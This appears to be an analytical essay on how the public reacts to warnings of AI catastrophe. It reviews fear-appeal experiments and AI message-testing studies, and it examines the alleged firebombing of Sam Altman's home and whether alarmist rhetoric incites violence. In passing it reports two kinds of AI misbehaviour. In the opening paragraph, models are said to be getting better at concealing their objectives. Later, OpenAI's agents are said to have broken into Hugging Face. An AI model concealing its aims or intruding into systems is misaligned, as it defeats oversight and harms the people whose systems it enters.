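Some focus groups have rejected warnings from AI executives, which is reasonable when the executives offer no evidence. But a speaker's wealth doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. Motives matter most when the audience has nothing else to go on. Outside researchers could test Anthropic's claim that its models are getting better at concealing their objectives, if they had enough access and did not depend on the company for their pay. Once they had published their results, Amodei's shares would no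 longer matter in judging the claim.

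## What frightening messages do to the people who hear them

Experiments since the 1960s, most of them about health, suggest that frightening messages usually persuade people, but only a little. Studies of AI warnings are fewer and smaller, and are often run by people who want the warnings to succeed. They tend to find that audiences become more pessimistic about AI, which counts against critics who say that alarm simply makes people stop listening. But none of them measured whether audiences trusted the speaker less afterwards, which is a large part of what the critics allege.

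Studies of frightening messages can measure five things: belief in the risk, worry about it, support for policies against it, action, and trust in the speaker. Belief and worry are easy to confuse, but people can believe in a risk without worrying about it. Most people, for example, believe they will die but don't think about it much.

### Acting on the danger or soothing the fear

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing a threat to them. Researchers often predict its effects with the extended parallel process model, which the communication scholar Kim Witte published in 1992. On this theory, a listener responds in steps:

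1. She judges the threat. How bad would it be, and could it happen to her? If it seems trivial or remote, she ignores the message.
2. If the threat frightens her, she asks whether anything would prevent it, and whether she could do that thing herself. Researchers call this perceived efficacy.
3. If efficacy seems high, she acts to reduce the danger. If it seems low, she can only reduce her fear, by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or resenting the message.

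*The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* reports a trial of warnings about heavy drinking. It uses "danger control" to mean acting on the threat and "fear control" to mean soothing the fear.

A smoker who hears that cigarettes will probably kill him can quit, and a nurse can tell him how. A member of the public who hears that superintelligence will kill everyone has no comparable option. She can write to her senator, but she may reasonably doubt that her letter will restrain OpenAI. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence was probably the most informative thing he said, but on Witte's theory it was also close to the worst thing to tell a frightened audience, because it gave them no way to reduce the danger.

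### What the health experiments found

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. They compared people who saw the most frightening version of a message with people who saw a milder version or none. They averaged whatever measures each experiment had of attitudes, intentions and behaviour into a single score.

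The frightening messages moved that score by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, a modest effect. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the more frightening message would be more persuaded about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the messages made no difference.

Tannenbaum and her team also tested predictions from competing theories, several of which bear on warnings about AI.

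| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Very frightening messages work better than moderately frightening ones | Partly supported |
| Very frightening messages work worse than moderately frightening ones | Not supported |
| Messages work better if they assure people that they can act and that acting will help | Supported |
| Messages without that assurance backfire | Not supported |
| Messages work better if they ask for a single act than for a repeated one | Supported |
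| Mentioning death helps or hurts, depending on the behaviour recommended | Not supported |

This table separates the strong and weak forms of the claim that alarm paralyses people. Leaving out the remedy makes a frightening message less effective, but on average it doesn't turn people against the advice. This supports critics who tell campaigners to offer their audience something to do, but not those who say that a warning without a remedy does more harm than silence, at least where health is concerned.

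The result about single acts is less encouraging for campaigners. A frightening message might get someone to sign a petition, but a political movement needs people who keep turning up for years.

According to an older theory, which *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* describes as an inverted U, fear helps up to a point and then makes people stop listening. The meta-analysis is evidence against this, although only 21 of its 248 samples included the three levels of fear needed for a proper test. A campaigner who chooses the more frightening of two wordings probably won't lose listeners, but may not gain many either.

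One of the researchers, Dolores Albarracín, went further in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015), saying of fear appeals that there were "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire". Other researchers still disagree. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which some opponents argue that fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases.

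Only 71 of the samples included a measure of fear, so the experiments show that frightening messages persuade people, but not that fear is the reason. There can also be very little evidence about what people do after hearing such messages. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one of the articles measured behaviour. In that experiment, people who saw a frightening flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get vaccinated than people who saw one without the fear appeal.

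More importantly, a health warning usually concerns a danger to the individual, for which doctors know a remedy. Extinction would happen to everybody at once, and people who fear it disagree about how to prevent it, so climate change is a closer comparison.

### Warnings about the climate

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer argued in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) that dire warnings can make people doubt global warming. Many people believe that the world is just, orderly and stable. A catastrophe that harms the innocent along with the guilty contradicts this belief, and doubting the catastrophe is easier than giving up the belief. The same could happen with warnings about AI. Someone who assumes that no government would let a company risk everyone's life has a reason to conclude that the risk can't be real.

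According to the Association for Psychological Science's *global warming warnings can backfire*, students (97 of them, per Blackman, 2011) answered questions about their politics, their doubts about global warming and how just they thought the world was. They then read a news article about warming. Half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and half read one that ended with possible solutions, such as technology to cut carbon emissions. Those who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical, especially if they believed strongly in a just world, while those who read about solutions became less sceptical.

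A second experiment tested whether strengthening people's belief in a just world would make them more sceptical, and its results also supported the theory. Resilience's *Dire messages about global warming can backfire, new study shows* reports that the researchers recruited only 45 participants for it, through the classified advertising site Craigslist.

The two endings in the first experiment differed in content as well as tone, since only one described a catastrophe and only the other offered a remedy. The students may have reacted to the missing remedy, as Witte would expect, so the experiment is poor evidence against a message that contains both. It was also much smaller than later studies.

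In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested eleven ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was to provoke negative emotions. A control group read a passage from a literary text. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share information on social media. Finally, they offered people a dull task, checking numbers on a screen for up to eight pages, and paid for a tree to be planted for each page completed.

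Negative emotion increased information sharing by 12.1 per cent, the most of the eleven methods. But people exposed to it seemed to plant fewer trees than the control group, perhaps partly because it took longer than most of the other methods and they ran out of patience. Some methods still reduced tree planting after the researchers adjusted for time, so impatience is probably not the whole explanation.

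The huge audience for Jacob Coxon's resignation post fits this pattern. People readily share frightening messages because sharing takes no effort, but they may be less likely to then do something tedious about the danger.

On average, none of the eleven methods reduced support for climate policies. But provoking negative emotions appeared to reduce support among people whose initial belief in climate change ranged from very low to moderate. Albarracín's statement that fear never backfires therefore looks too strong when the subject is politics.

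Frightening messages reduced support for action among people who doubted climate change, and this matters more for AI because doubt is more common. The average participant rated their belief in climate change at about 86 out of 100, while far fewer people are that sure about extinction by AI. If people who doubt the AI risk react the same way, frightening messages would reduce support for action among a large part of the public. That is the best reason in this research to worry about alarmist framing, though it is an inference from another subject.

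### Ninety-seven readers of a "Doomsday" packet

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found that it made little difference. To check that reading could change anyone's mind in a single sitting, they also gave 100 Americans a packet called "Doomsday", with excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other large-scale harms. One excerpt warned that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". They kept the answers of the 97 readers who passed a comprehension test.

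The table shows how those readers' views changed. The Bayes factor measures how many times better the data fit the hypothesis that views changed than the hypothesis that they did not.

| Subject | Result after reading | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society | More negative | 147,324 to 1 for a change |
| Whether testing can make AI safe | Less confident | 37 to 1 for a change |
| Whether AI will replace people at work | Little or no change | 7 to 1 against a change |
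| Users' responsibility for harm | Little or no change | 4.8 to 1 against a change |
| Developers' responsibility for harm | Little or no change | 3.3 to 1 against a change |
| The AI system's own responsibility for harm | Inconclusive | – |
| Whether people will lose control of AI | Inconclusive | – |

The packet clearly made readers gloomier about AI in general. The result for beliefs about loss of control was inconclusive, which is odd because such articles are meant above all to change those beliefs. Perhaps readers felt that something bad was coming without accepting any particular account of it.

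The fall in confidence about testing matters because testing is one of the main remedies that safety campaigners propose. If readers became more frightened and less sure that the remedy works, they moved toward the combination that Witte associates with denial and avoidance. But this result is less secure than its Bayes factor suggests. To avoid repetition, Hou and her colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and gave everyone the two sets in the same order. If the second set invited more doubtful answers, confidence would seem to fall whatever people had read. The questions about loss of control and responsibility have the same flaw, but the question about society, which produced the strongest result, does not.

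Critics such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru want people to hold companies responsible for the harm their systems do, and might fear that doom stories make people less likely to do so. The readers did not blame developers noticeably less. But one of the scenarios concerned a chatbot that gives a customer the wrong opening hours for a restaurant, and reading about the end of the world would probably not change anyone's opinion about that.

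The analysis of the Doomsday packet only compares readers' survey answers before and after they read it. Another 718 people read neutral packets and answered the same surveys, so they could serve as a control group.

### Three minutes of reading and an evening at Harvard

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had 100 Americans each spend about three minutes reading one of four texts about catastrophic risk. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned, and about 80 per cent said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

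He concluded that public opinion is highly "tractable", but the study is too weak to support that. He had no control group, and he asked people whether the text had changed their minds, which encourages them to say yes out of politeness. Twenty of the participants were his friends and family. A story about gradually losing control did best and an explanation of how AI pursues goals too literally did worst, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

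*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which studied a Harvard book event in March 2026, is more careful. Nate Soares argued for 13 minutes that superintelligence would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of about 180 people who attended, 89 filled in the same anonymous survey before and after.

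The median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. That jump makes the change look larger than it was, because the survey offered only seven ranges and the median moved from one (40 to 60 per cent) to the next. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

People who had heard little about the subject moved the most.

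| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

(One other person had heard nothing.) Soares might say the arguments are strong and newcomers had not heard them before, while a sceptic might say newcomers are easier to persuade of anything and the self-described experts knew the weak points. The numbers fit both explanations, and only two experts lowered their estimates, which is far too few to decide between them. A similar evening with Steven Pinker would help, because if newcomers moved as far towards his view, their movement would not show who was right.

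Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The study had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unimpressed, the results exaggerate the effect. Still, nobody in the least experienced group became less worried, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that blunt talk of extinction puts newcomers off. This evidence doesn't cover newcomers who would never attend such an event, who are most of the public.

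### Extinction against jobs and children

Critics of alarmist framing can cite one AI study that directly supports them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Those about existential risk scored lowest.

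Trippenbach and his colleagues, most of whom work for campaigning or policy organisations, conclude that existential risk doesn't mobilise the public, but they did not measure whether anybody took action. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, and respondents picked the most and the least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition in mind. People are often poor judges of what would make them act, and the focus groups give particular reason to doubt the winning theme, jobs. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

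A forced choice also shows only how the messages compare with one another. One theme would come first and another last whether all 18 messages were persuasive or all were useless. The ranking is helpful to a campaigner with money for a single advertisement, but it doesn't show whether an extinction message is worse than no message.

The paper's abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the fuller results it ranked last or second to last for most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme well, and one badly received line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

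Trippenbach and his co-authors offer three explanations for why extinction fared poorly, which they admit they inferred from research on other subjects. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

The explanation about death is the weakest. It comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions about fear appeals and found support for none, although 89 of their 248 samples involved messages that mentioned death. Trippenbach's own results don't fit the theory well either. Messages about weapons of mass destruction presumably also make people think of death, yet they did better than messages about inequality.

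The lack of a personal connection is more plausible. In the 63-country study, making climate change feel closer was the best way to strengthen belief in it, though that also seemed to reduce tree planting. Trippenbach and his colleagues address a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which they credit with raising public concern about nuclear war. They reply that many viewers remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, and everybody had seen pictures of Hiroshima. As of October 2025, AI had caused no comparable disaster.

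The same paper uses Google search data to argue that extinction warnings have failed to interest people in regulation. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the open letters of 2023 and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Its authors concede that search data are volatile. Their evidence also predates Coxon's resignation, which showed that an extinction warning can provoke a political response.

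### Executives and a break-in

In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious played scripts about AI risk to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each sentence. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises two rounds of these tests.

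The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that the catastrophic risks no longer sounded like fearmongering.

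This supports the people who ask for better evidence instead of bigger claims. It also fits Trippenbach's point about familiar examples, since the break-in gave people something concrete to picture.

The summary gives no scores or number of participants, so it is unclear how large "sizable" is. The August script also differed in other ways, any of which might have helped. Engagious dropped the argument that AI makes people stupid, which had been poorly received because users didn't think it was happening to them, and said instead that AI is dehumanising. It also acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction, and participants then started naming films, from *2001: A Space Odyssey* to *Terminator*.

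In the July round, participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they were worried about a catastrophe. The policies included government tests of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and an emergency "kill switch". A campaigner who wants only these measures may not need to mention extinction. But agreeing with a policy in a focus group is easy. The public ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment in a five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues cite. Politicians can safely ignore a popular measure if it doesn't affect how people vote. Fear might make people care more about policies they already favour, but none of these studies tested that.

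### Trust in the speaker

Most of the AI studies stop well before action, and all of them leave out trust.

| Study | Belief | Worry | Policy support | Action | Trust in the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Wilson | No | Yes, by self-report | Yes, by self-report | No | No |
| Harvard event | Yes | No | Only as a "global priority" | No | No |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | No | No | No | Only people's own guesses | No |
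| Engagious | Yes, without scores | No scores | Yes, without scores | No | Only indirectly |

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on extinction headlines, the largest on AI, also measured beliefs about the risks, not trust in the people giving the warnings.

The Engagious groups come closest to showing that alarm reduces trust in the speaker, since conservatives responded badly to a script that relied on Musk, Altman and Amodei. But they may have distrusted the three executives long before they heard the script. To show that alarm was the cause, a researcher would have to find that people trusted a speaker less after the warning than they would have without it.

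*Appeal to fear in health care* lists three ways people defend themselves against a message that makes them anxious, as described by the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach in 1953. People stop paying attention, they avoid or play down the subject, or they become aggressive towards the communicator and reject his arguments. Someone who reacts aggressively might well call the speaker a doomer. If that happens often, a warning could frighten most of its audience as intended and still leave a minority hostile to the scientist who gave it, and an average score for worry would not show that hostility.

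Kotcher and colleagues' experiment on campaigning scientists suggests the opposite, but they varied what the scientist asked for, not how frightening his message was.

Testing the charge properly would not be difficult. A researcher could write two articles by a fictional computer scientist with the same evidence and proposal, one in sober language and the other in the language of extinction. With about 400 readers for each article, she would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting a loss of trust as small as 0.2 standard deviations. Trippenbach and his colleagues surveyed more people than that in two days. A month later, she could show both groups a report by the same scientist that a hospital's software misses tumours in some patients, and see which group believed him more.

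## Violence, threats and the effect of extreme voices

Someone who believes a handful of executives are about to kill everyone may decide that attacking them is self-defence. Critics of alarmist framing fear that apocalyptic warnings will lead a few listeners to violence, and that the public will then judge everyone who worries about AI by those few.

The worry is that a person who trusts the kind of sum Huw Price uses to argue for caution could talk himself into almost any crime. By that sum, an act that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save eight lives on average. This is bad reasoning even for someone who is certain that AI is dangerous, because he can't know that an attack would lower the risk. Rival companies would carry on, the victim's company would appoint a successor, and politicians would have an excuse to ignore everybody who wants regulation. An attack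 could just as easily raise the risk by one in a billion, which would add eight expected deaths to the harm done to the victim, but a frightened person may not consider that.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Later that morning, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters.

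Federal prosecutors allege that he travelled to California to kill Altman and told people at the headquarters he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he was carrying a document titled "Your Last Warning", which called for the killing of AI executives and investors and asked others to join him. The document also referred to humanity's "impending extinction", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026).

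These are allegations. The Justice Department's announcement first states as fact that he "threw" the device, and only later uses "allegedly" and notes that the law presumes him innocent.

The federal charges carry up to 20 years in prison for explosives and up to 10 for an unregistered firearm. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reports that local prosecutors added charges of attempted murder and attempted arson. The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home* reports two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. The state charges carry 19 years to life.

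Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, had called the case "a property crime, at best" and accused prosecutors of exploiting a vulnerable young man's illness to win favour with a billionaire. She also said he had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel, to find out whether she had helped him.

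At a hearing on 8 July, Ward said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which usually means treatment instead of prosecution, but that the defence was not seeking it for now. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. No report of the outcome has been found.

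Before the attack on Sam Altman, the suspect told the makers of a podcast, *The Last Invention*, that AI would probably end the human race. According to Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, he also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in that exchange, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the head of a health insurer. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* reports that he used the name "Butlerian Jihadist" online, after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

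### What Yudkowsky wrote in TIME

Critics had accused doomers of violent language long before the attack, mostly because of Eliezer Yudkowsky's TIME article of March 2023. In it, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, under an international agreement with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, he wanted governments to be less afraid of war than of a breach of the halt, and to be willing to destroy the data centre by airstrike. He also considered preventing extinction by AI a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange.

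Techdirt shortened the line about an airstrike in Yudkowsky's TIME article to "data centers should be bombed" and accused him of explicitly advocating violent solutions. It also cited the article with the airstrike line as its title, although TIME's headline was a call to "shut it all down". Yann LeCun, then at Meta, called the doomers' rhetoric "dangerous and unethical" and compared their movement to an apocalyptic religion.

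The short version of Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb data centres leaves out who would do the bombing and under what conditions. Yudkowsky has said that he meant states enforcing an agreement, and has rejected violence by individuals as wrong and useless. Most people make a similar distinction when they accept that police may use force against burglars but would be appalled if a neighbour imprisoned one. An agreement that covers every company might also end the race between them, whereas an attack on one executive would not. And a government that knows about the threat in advance can avoid the airstrike by not building the data centre.

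The proposed airstrike could kill the people who work in the building and start a war between nuclear powers, a risk that Yudkowsky openly accepted. That is a good reason to call the proposal reckless foreign policy, but not incitement. The more serious worry is that a reader might remember that the article ranks almost anything above superintelligence, but forget its rule about who may use force. No one knows whether any reader has done so, and the Justice Department did not mention the article when it announced the charges against Moreno-Gama.

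### From the end of the world to a crime

Jordyn Abrams's July 2026 essay for Tech Policy Press gives the fullest version of the incitement argument. Abrams thinks that people who expect the apocalypse tolerate more risk, which makes them more willing to support or commit extreme acts. If they believe the world is about to end, ordinary moral rules may seem to no longer apply. She therefore wants AI's leaders to discuss the dangers openly but base what they say on facts, not fear.

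Most of Abrams's examples of apocalyptic language come from the industry, including Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic, so it is harder to blame the campaigners alone. Two days after the attack, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". But Techdirt quotes Altman himself as having once described the bad outcome as "lights out for all of us". Abrams also cites lectures in which the investor Peter Thiel warned of a "luddite antichrist", which would make a listener who took it literally afraid of AI's critics.

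Abrams's argument holds only if the warnings make people expect a catastrophe, this expectation makes violence more acceptable to them, and it leads some of them to commit violence they would not otherwise have committed. Experiments on AI warnings give some support to the first step, since readers do become gloomier. For the other two steps, Abrams relies mainly on general claims about apocalyptic belief and on individual cases.

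She cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans thought they were living in the end times. That is roughly 100 million adults, and almost none of them attack anybody. Expecting the end of the world may still make violence more likely, but the starting risk is very low, and the poll can't show whether there is any increase.

The cases are quite different from one another:

- Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, ended his bombing campaign in the 1990s, long before AI executives began to talk about extinction. He shows that hatred of technology can turn murderous without them.
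- The Zizians, a cult-like group that Abrams says has been linked to six deaths, grew out of the rationalist community, where worry about AI is common. Their leader came to think that violence against the threat was justified. Abrams notes that this leader does not represent the community.
- Islamic State used an apocalyptic vision to give its followers a sense of urgency.
- White supremacist "accelerationists" want to hasten the collapse of the existing order.

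Islamic State and the accelerationists are poor comparisons because they welcomed the upheaval they foretold, whereas people who warn about AI want to prevent one. The Zizians are the closest match, but a list of violent believers leaves out the peaceful ones. To find out whether believing in AI doom makes violence more likely, a researcher would need to compare how often believers and similar non-believers become violent.

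As evidence, the attack on Altman's home has the same limits. If the allegations are true, a man who feared extinction tried to kill an AI executive, so the fear has accompanied violence at least once. But the allegations don't show what he would have done if he had never heard of the danger. If he was psychotic, as his lawyer says, he might have fixed on another enemy. Or the illness may have made him violent and the warnings given him a target. The warnings would then be partly responsible for the danger to Altman, but milder ones might only have moved the danger to somebody else.

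People can turn violent over AI without believing it will cause human extinction. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired shots into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre, and he found a note reading "No data centers". Police had not named a suspect or a motive. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton group that tracks political violence, counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. People who live near data centres mostly complain about electricity bills and noise. Campaigners who talk only about present harms therefore can't assume that their own language won't encourage violence.

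Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has found that a growing number of Americans tolerate violence against officials or corporations in support of their beliefs. This trend gives people who speak to large audiences more reason to be careful, whatever their cause. It also makes it harder to attribute any particular crime to talk about AI.

Researchers could test trust in the speaker by showing readers either a sober or an apocalyptic version of the same warning. If they also asked how far readers approve of attacks on AI companies, the experiment could test part of this argument too. No such study has turned up. Even a large one could measure only approval, because violence itself is far too rare. If warnings drove one listener in ten million to violence, an experiment with 10,000 people would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of including such a person.

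### What the safety groups said

The main safety groups immediately condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes the scrutiny faced by two protest groups with similar names, both of which denied that the suspect had ever been a member.

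PauseAI campaigns for a halt to AI development until safety measures catch up. According to its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), the suspect joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they thought was ambiguous. After the attack, a moderator began deleting his messages, which is routine when the group bans someone, and stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

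Stop AI, which wants to end the development of advanced AI, said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him it would, and he stopped posting. The group also disclosed that it had removed its co-founders the year before, after they made "provocative statements regarding violence". Critics are therefore right that the organised movement included extreme voices, though in this case the movement had already acted against them.

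PauseAI argues that peaceful groups make violence less likely because, without organised protests and petitions, frightened people would be alone, with nobody to urge restraint. This is plausible and fits research on fear appeals, which finds that people respond better to a threat when they can do something useful about it. But the argument also serves PauseAI's interests, and nobody can count the attacks that a petition prevented. If the charges are true, the accused carried out this attack despite two years on the server and a moderator's warning.

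Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, thought it wrong to hold the AI safety community responsible. But he said that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme acts, so preventing radicalisation has to be "an active, ongoing effort".

The attack does not change whether the warnings are true. If a newspaper proves that a factory is poisoning a town's water and a reader burns the factory down, the water is still poisoned and the newspaper was still right to print the story. But the newspaper would deserve some of the blame if it had also printed the manager's home address or told readers that he must be stopped by any means. Someone who warns about AI can give the full evidence for the danger without presenting a named executive as a murderer, and can say plainly that violence is wrong and would not help.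 This does not weaken the warning, so the problem is easier to resolve than the dispute about how blunt a peaceful warning should be.

People at OpenAI also disagreed about what the attack meant for critics. Chris Lehane, who runs its global policy, told the San Francisco Standard that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers". After reading Lehane's full remarks, Wolfe said Lehane had acknowledged legitimate reasons for concern. Altman wrote that he sympathised with people who distrust technology, but wanted everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

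### Do extremists hurt the moderates?

Coverage of the attack soon used the "doomer" label. Fortune published the Associated Press's profile of the suspect, by Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, under a web address that called him a "20 year old AI doomer". Maxime Fournes, who heads PauseAI, feared that such attacks would discredit an overwhelmingly peaceful movement. Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford, was less pessimistic, telling Duffy that radical outbursts have sometimes made a movement's moderate wing more credible.

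The radical flank effect is the influence, good or bad, that a movement's extreme members have on support for its moderates. The public might think the moderates guilty by association, or might find them reasonable by comparison. Historical cases are poor evidence of which happens more often, because some groups turn to violence only after a moderate rival has begun to succeed, which can make the violence look like the cause of the success.

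*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided this problem with two online experiments on Americans, one about animal rights (1,116 people) and one about the climate (1,656). Each participant read about two campaign groups, and the researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics. Its aims were either moderate, such as phasing out fossil fuels over 15 years, or radical, such as ending their use within one. Its tactics were either peaceful, such as marches and teach-ins, or radical. In the radical version, the animal activists blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence, while the climate activists damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

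Everybody then read the same description of a second, moderate group. The table shows what they thought of it.

| Opinion of the moderate group | First group peaceful | First group used radical tactics | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 | 0.14 |
| Animal rights: identification (7-point scale) | 4.09 | 4.44 | 0.19 |
| Climate: support (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 | 0.14 |
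| Climate: identification (100-point scale) | 53.8 | 59.0 | 0.17 |
| Climate: willingness to act (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 | 0.13 |

In both experiments, the radical tactics increased support for the moderate group by a small but statistically significant amount. Participants saw the moderate group as less extreme, identified with it more and so supported it more, although the order of those steps is partly an assumption. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

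Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them. In the animal experiment, support for the group was 2.99 out of 7 when it used radical tactics and 3.94 when it was peaceful. The tactics didn't help the wider cause either, since participants became no more supportive of climate policy or of eating less meat. Because each group combined several tactics, the results can't show whether, for example, blocking a road has a different effect from throwing stones.

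Radical aims hardly affected the moderates. In the climate experiment they made no significant difference to any measure, and in the animal experiment they made people identify with the moderates slightly more but did not affect support for them. Yudkowsky's aims are radical, but he pursues them through books and articles, which are not radical tactics. On this evidence, his demand for a worldwide halt would neither discredit people who want safety tests nor make them look much more reasonable.

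The experiments do not show that the firebomb helped the AI safety movement. Attempted murder is far worse than anything the participants read about. They also read about two clearly separate groups within minutes of each other, which Simpson and colleagues admit may have favoured a contrast between them. The researchers expect the effect to shrink, and perhaps reverse, when opponents persuade people that moderates and extremists are the same, which nobody in the experiments tried to do. Krishnan's remark about "the doomers" and the web address both conflated the two. Prompt condemnation like that from PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute should help counter this.

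No known poll compares trust in AI safety groups before and after April. The attack did not stop politicians from discussing AI risk. Within a week, President Trump told Fox Business that there should be a "kill switch" for AI, and politicians still responded to Jacob Coxon's warning in September. By then, the break-in at Hugging Face had probably done far more for the movement's credibility than the events at Altman's gate.

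## Whether to speak bluntly: the argument among people who fear catastrophe

People who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about how bluntly to warn of it. Some say outright that superintelligence will kill everybody and that governments must ban it. Others think the danger is serious but uncertain, and ask for measures a legislature might pass this year, such as safety tests. Scott Alexander ran into this disagreement while giving out grants for AI safety. He asked the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) why he should fund it instead of better-connected groups, and the answer was "moral clarity".

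Alexander, who is on the measured side, tells this story in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. He thinks both sides say what they believe, and that each also considers its own message better public relations. That coincidence is a little suspicious, because people usually find their own opinions persuasive. Each side's confidence is therefore weak evidence of how a stranger would react.

### The case for bluntness

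In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI says it wants the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It would like humanity to build superintelligence one day, but only once somebody knows how to do it safely. In the meantime, it asks governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the agreements and controls on computing power that would let them halt dangerous work.

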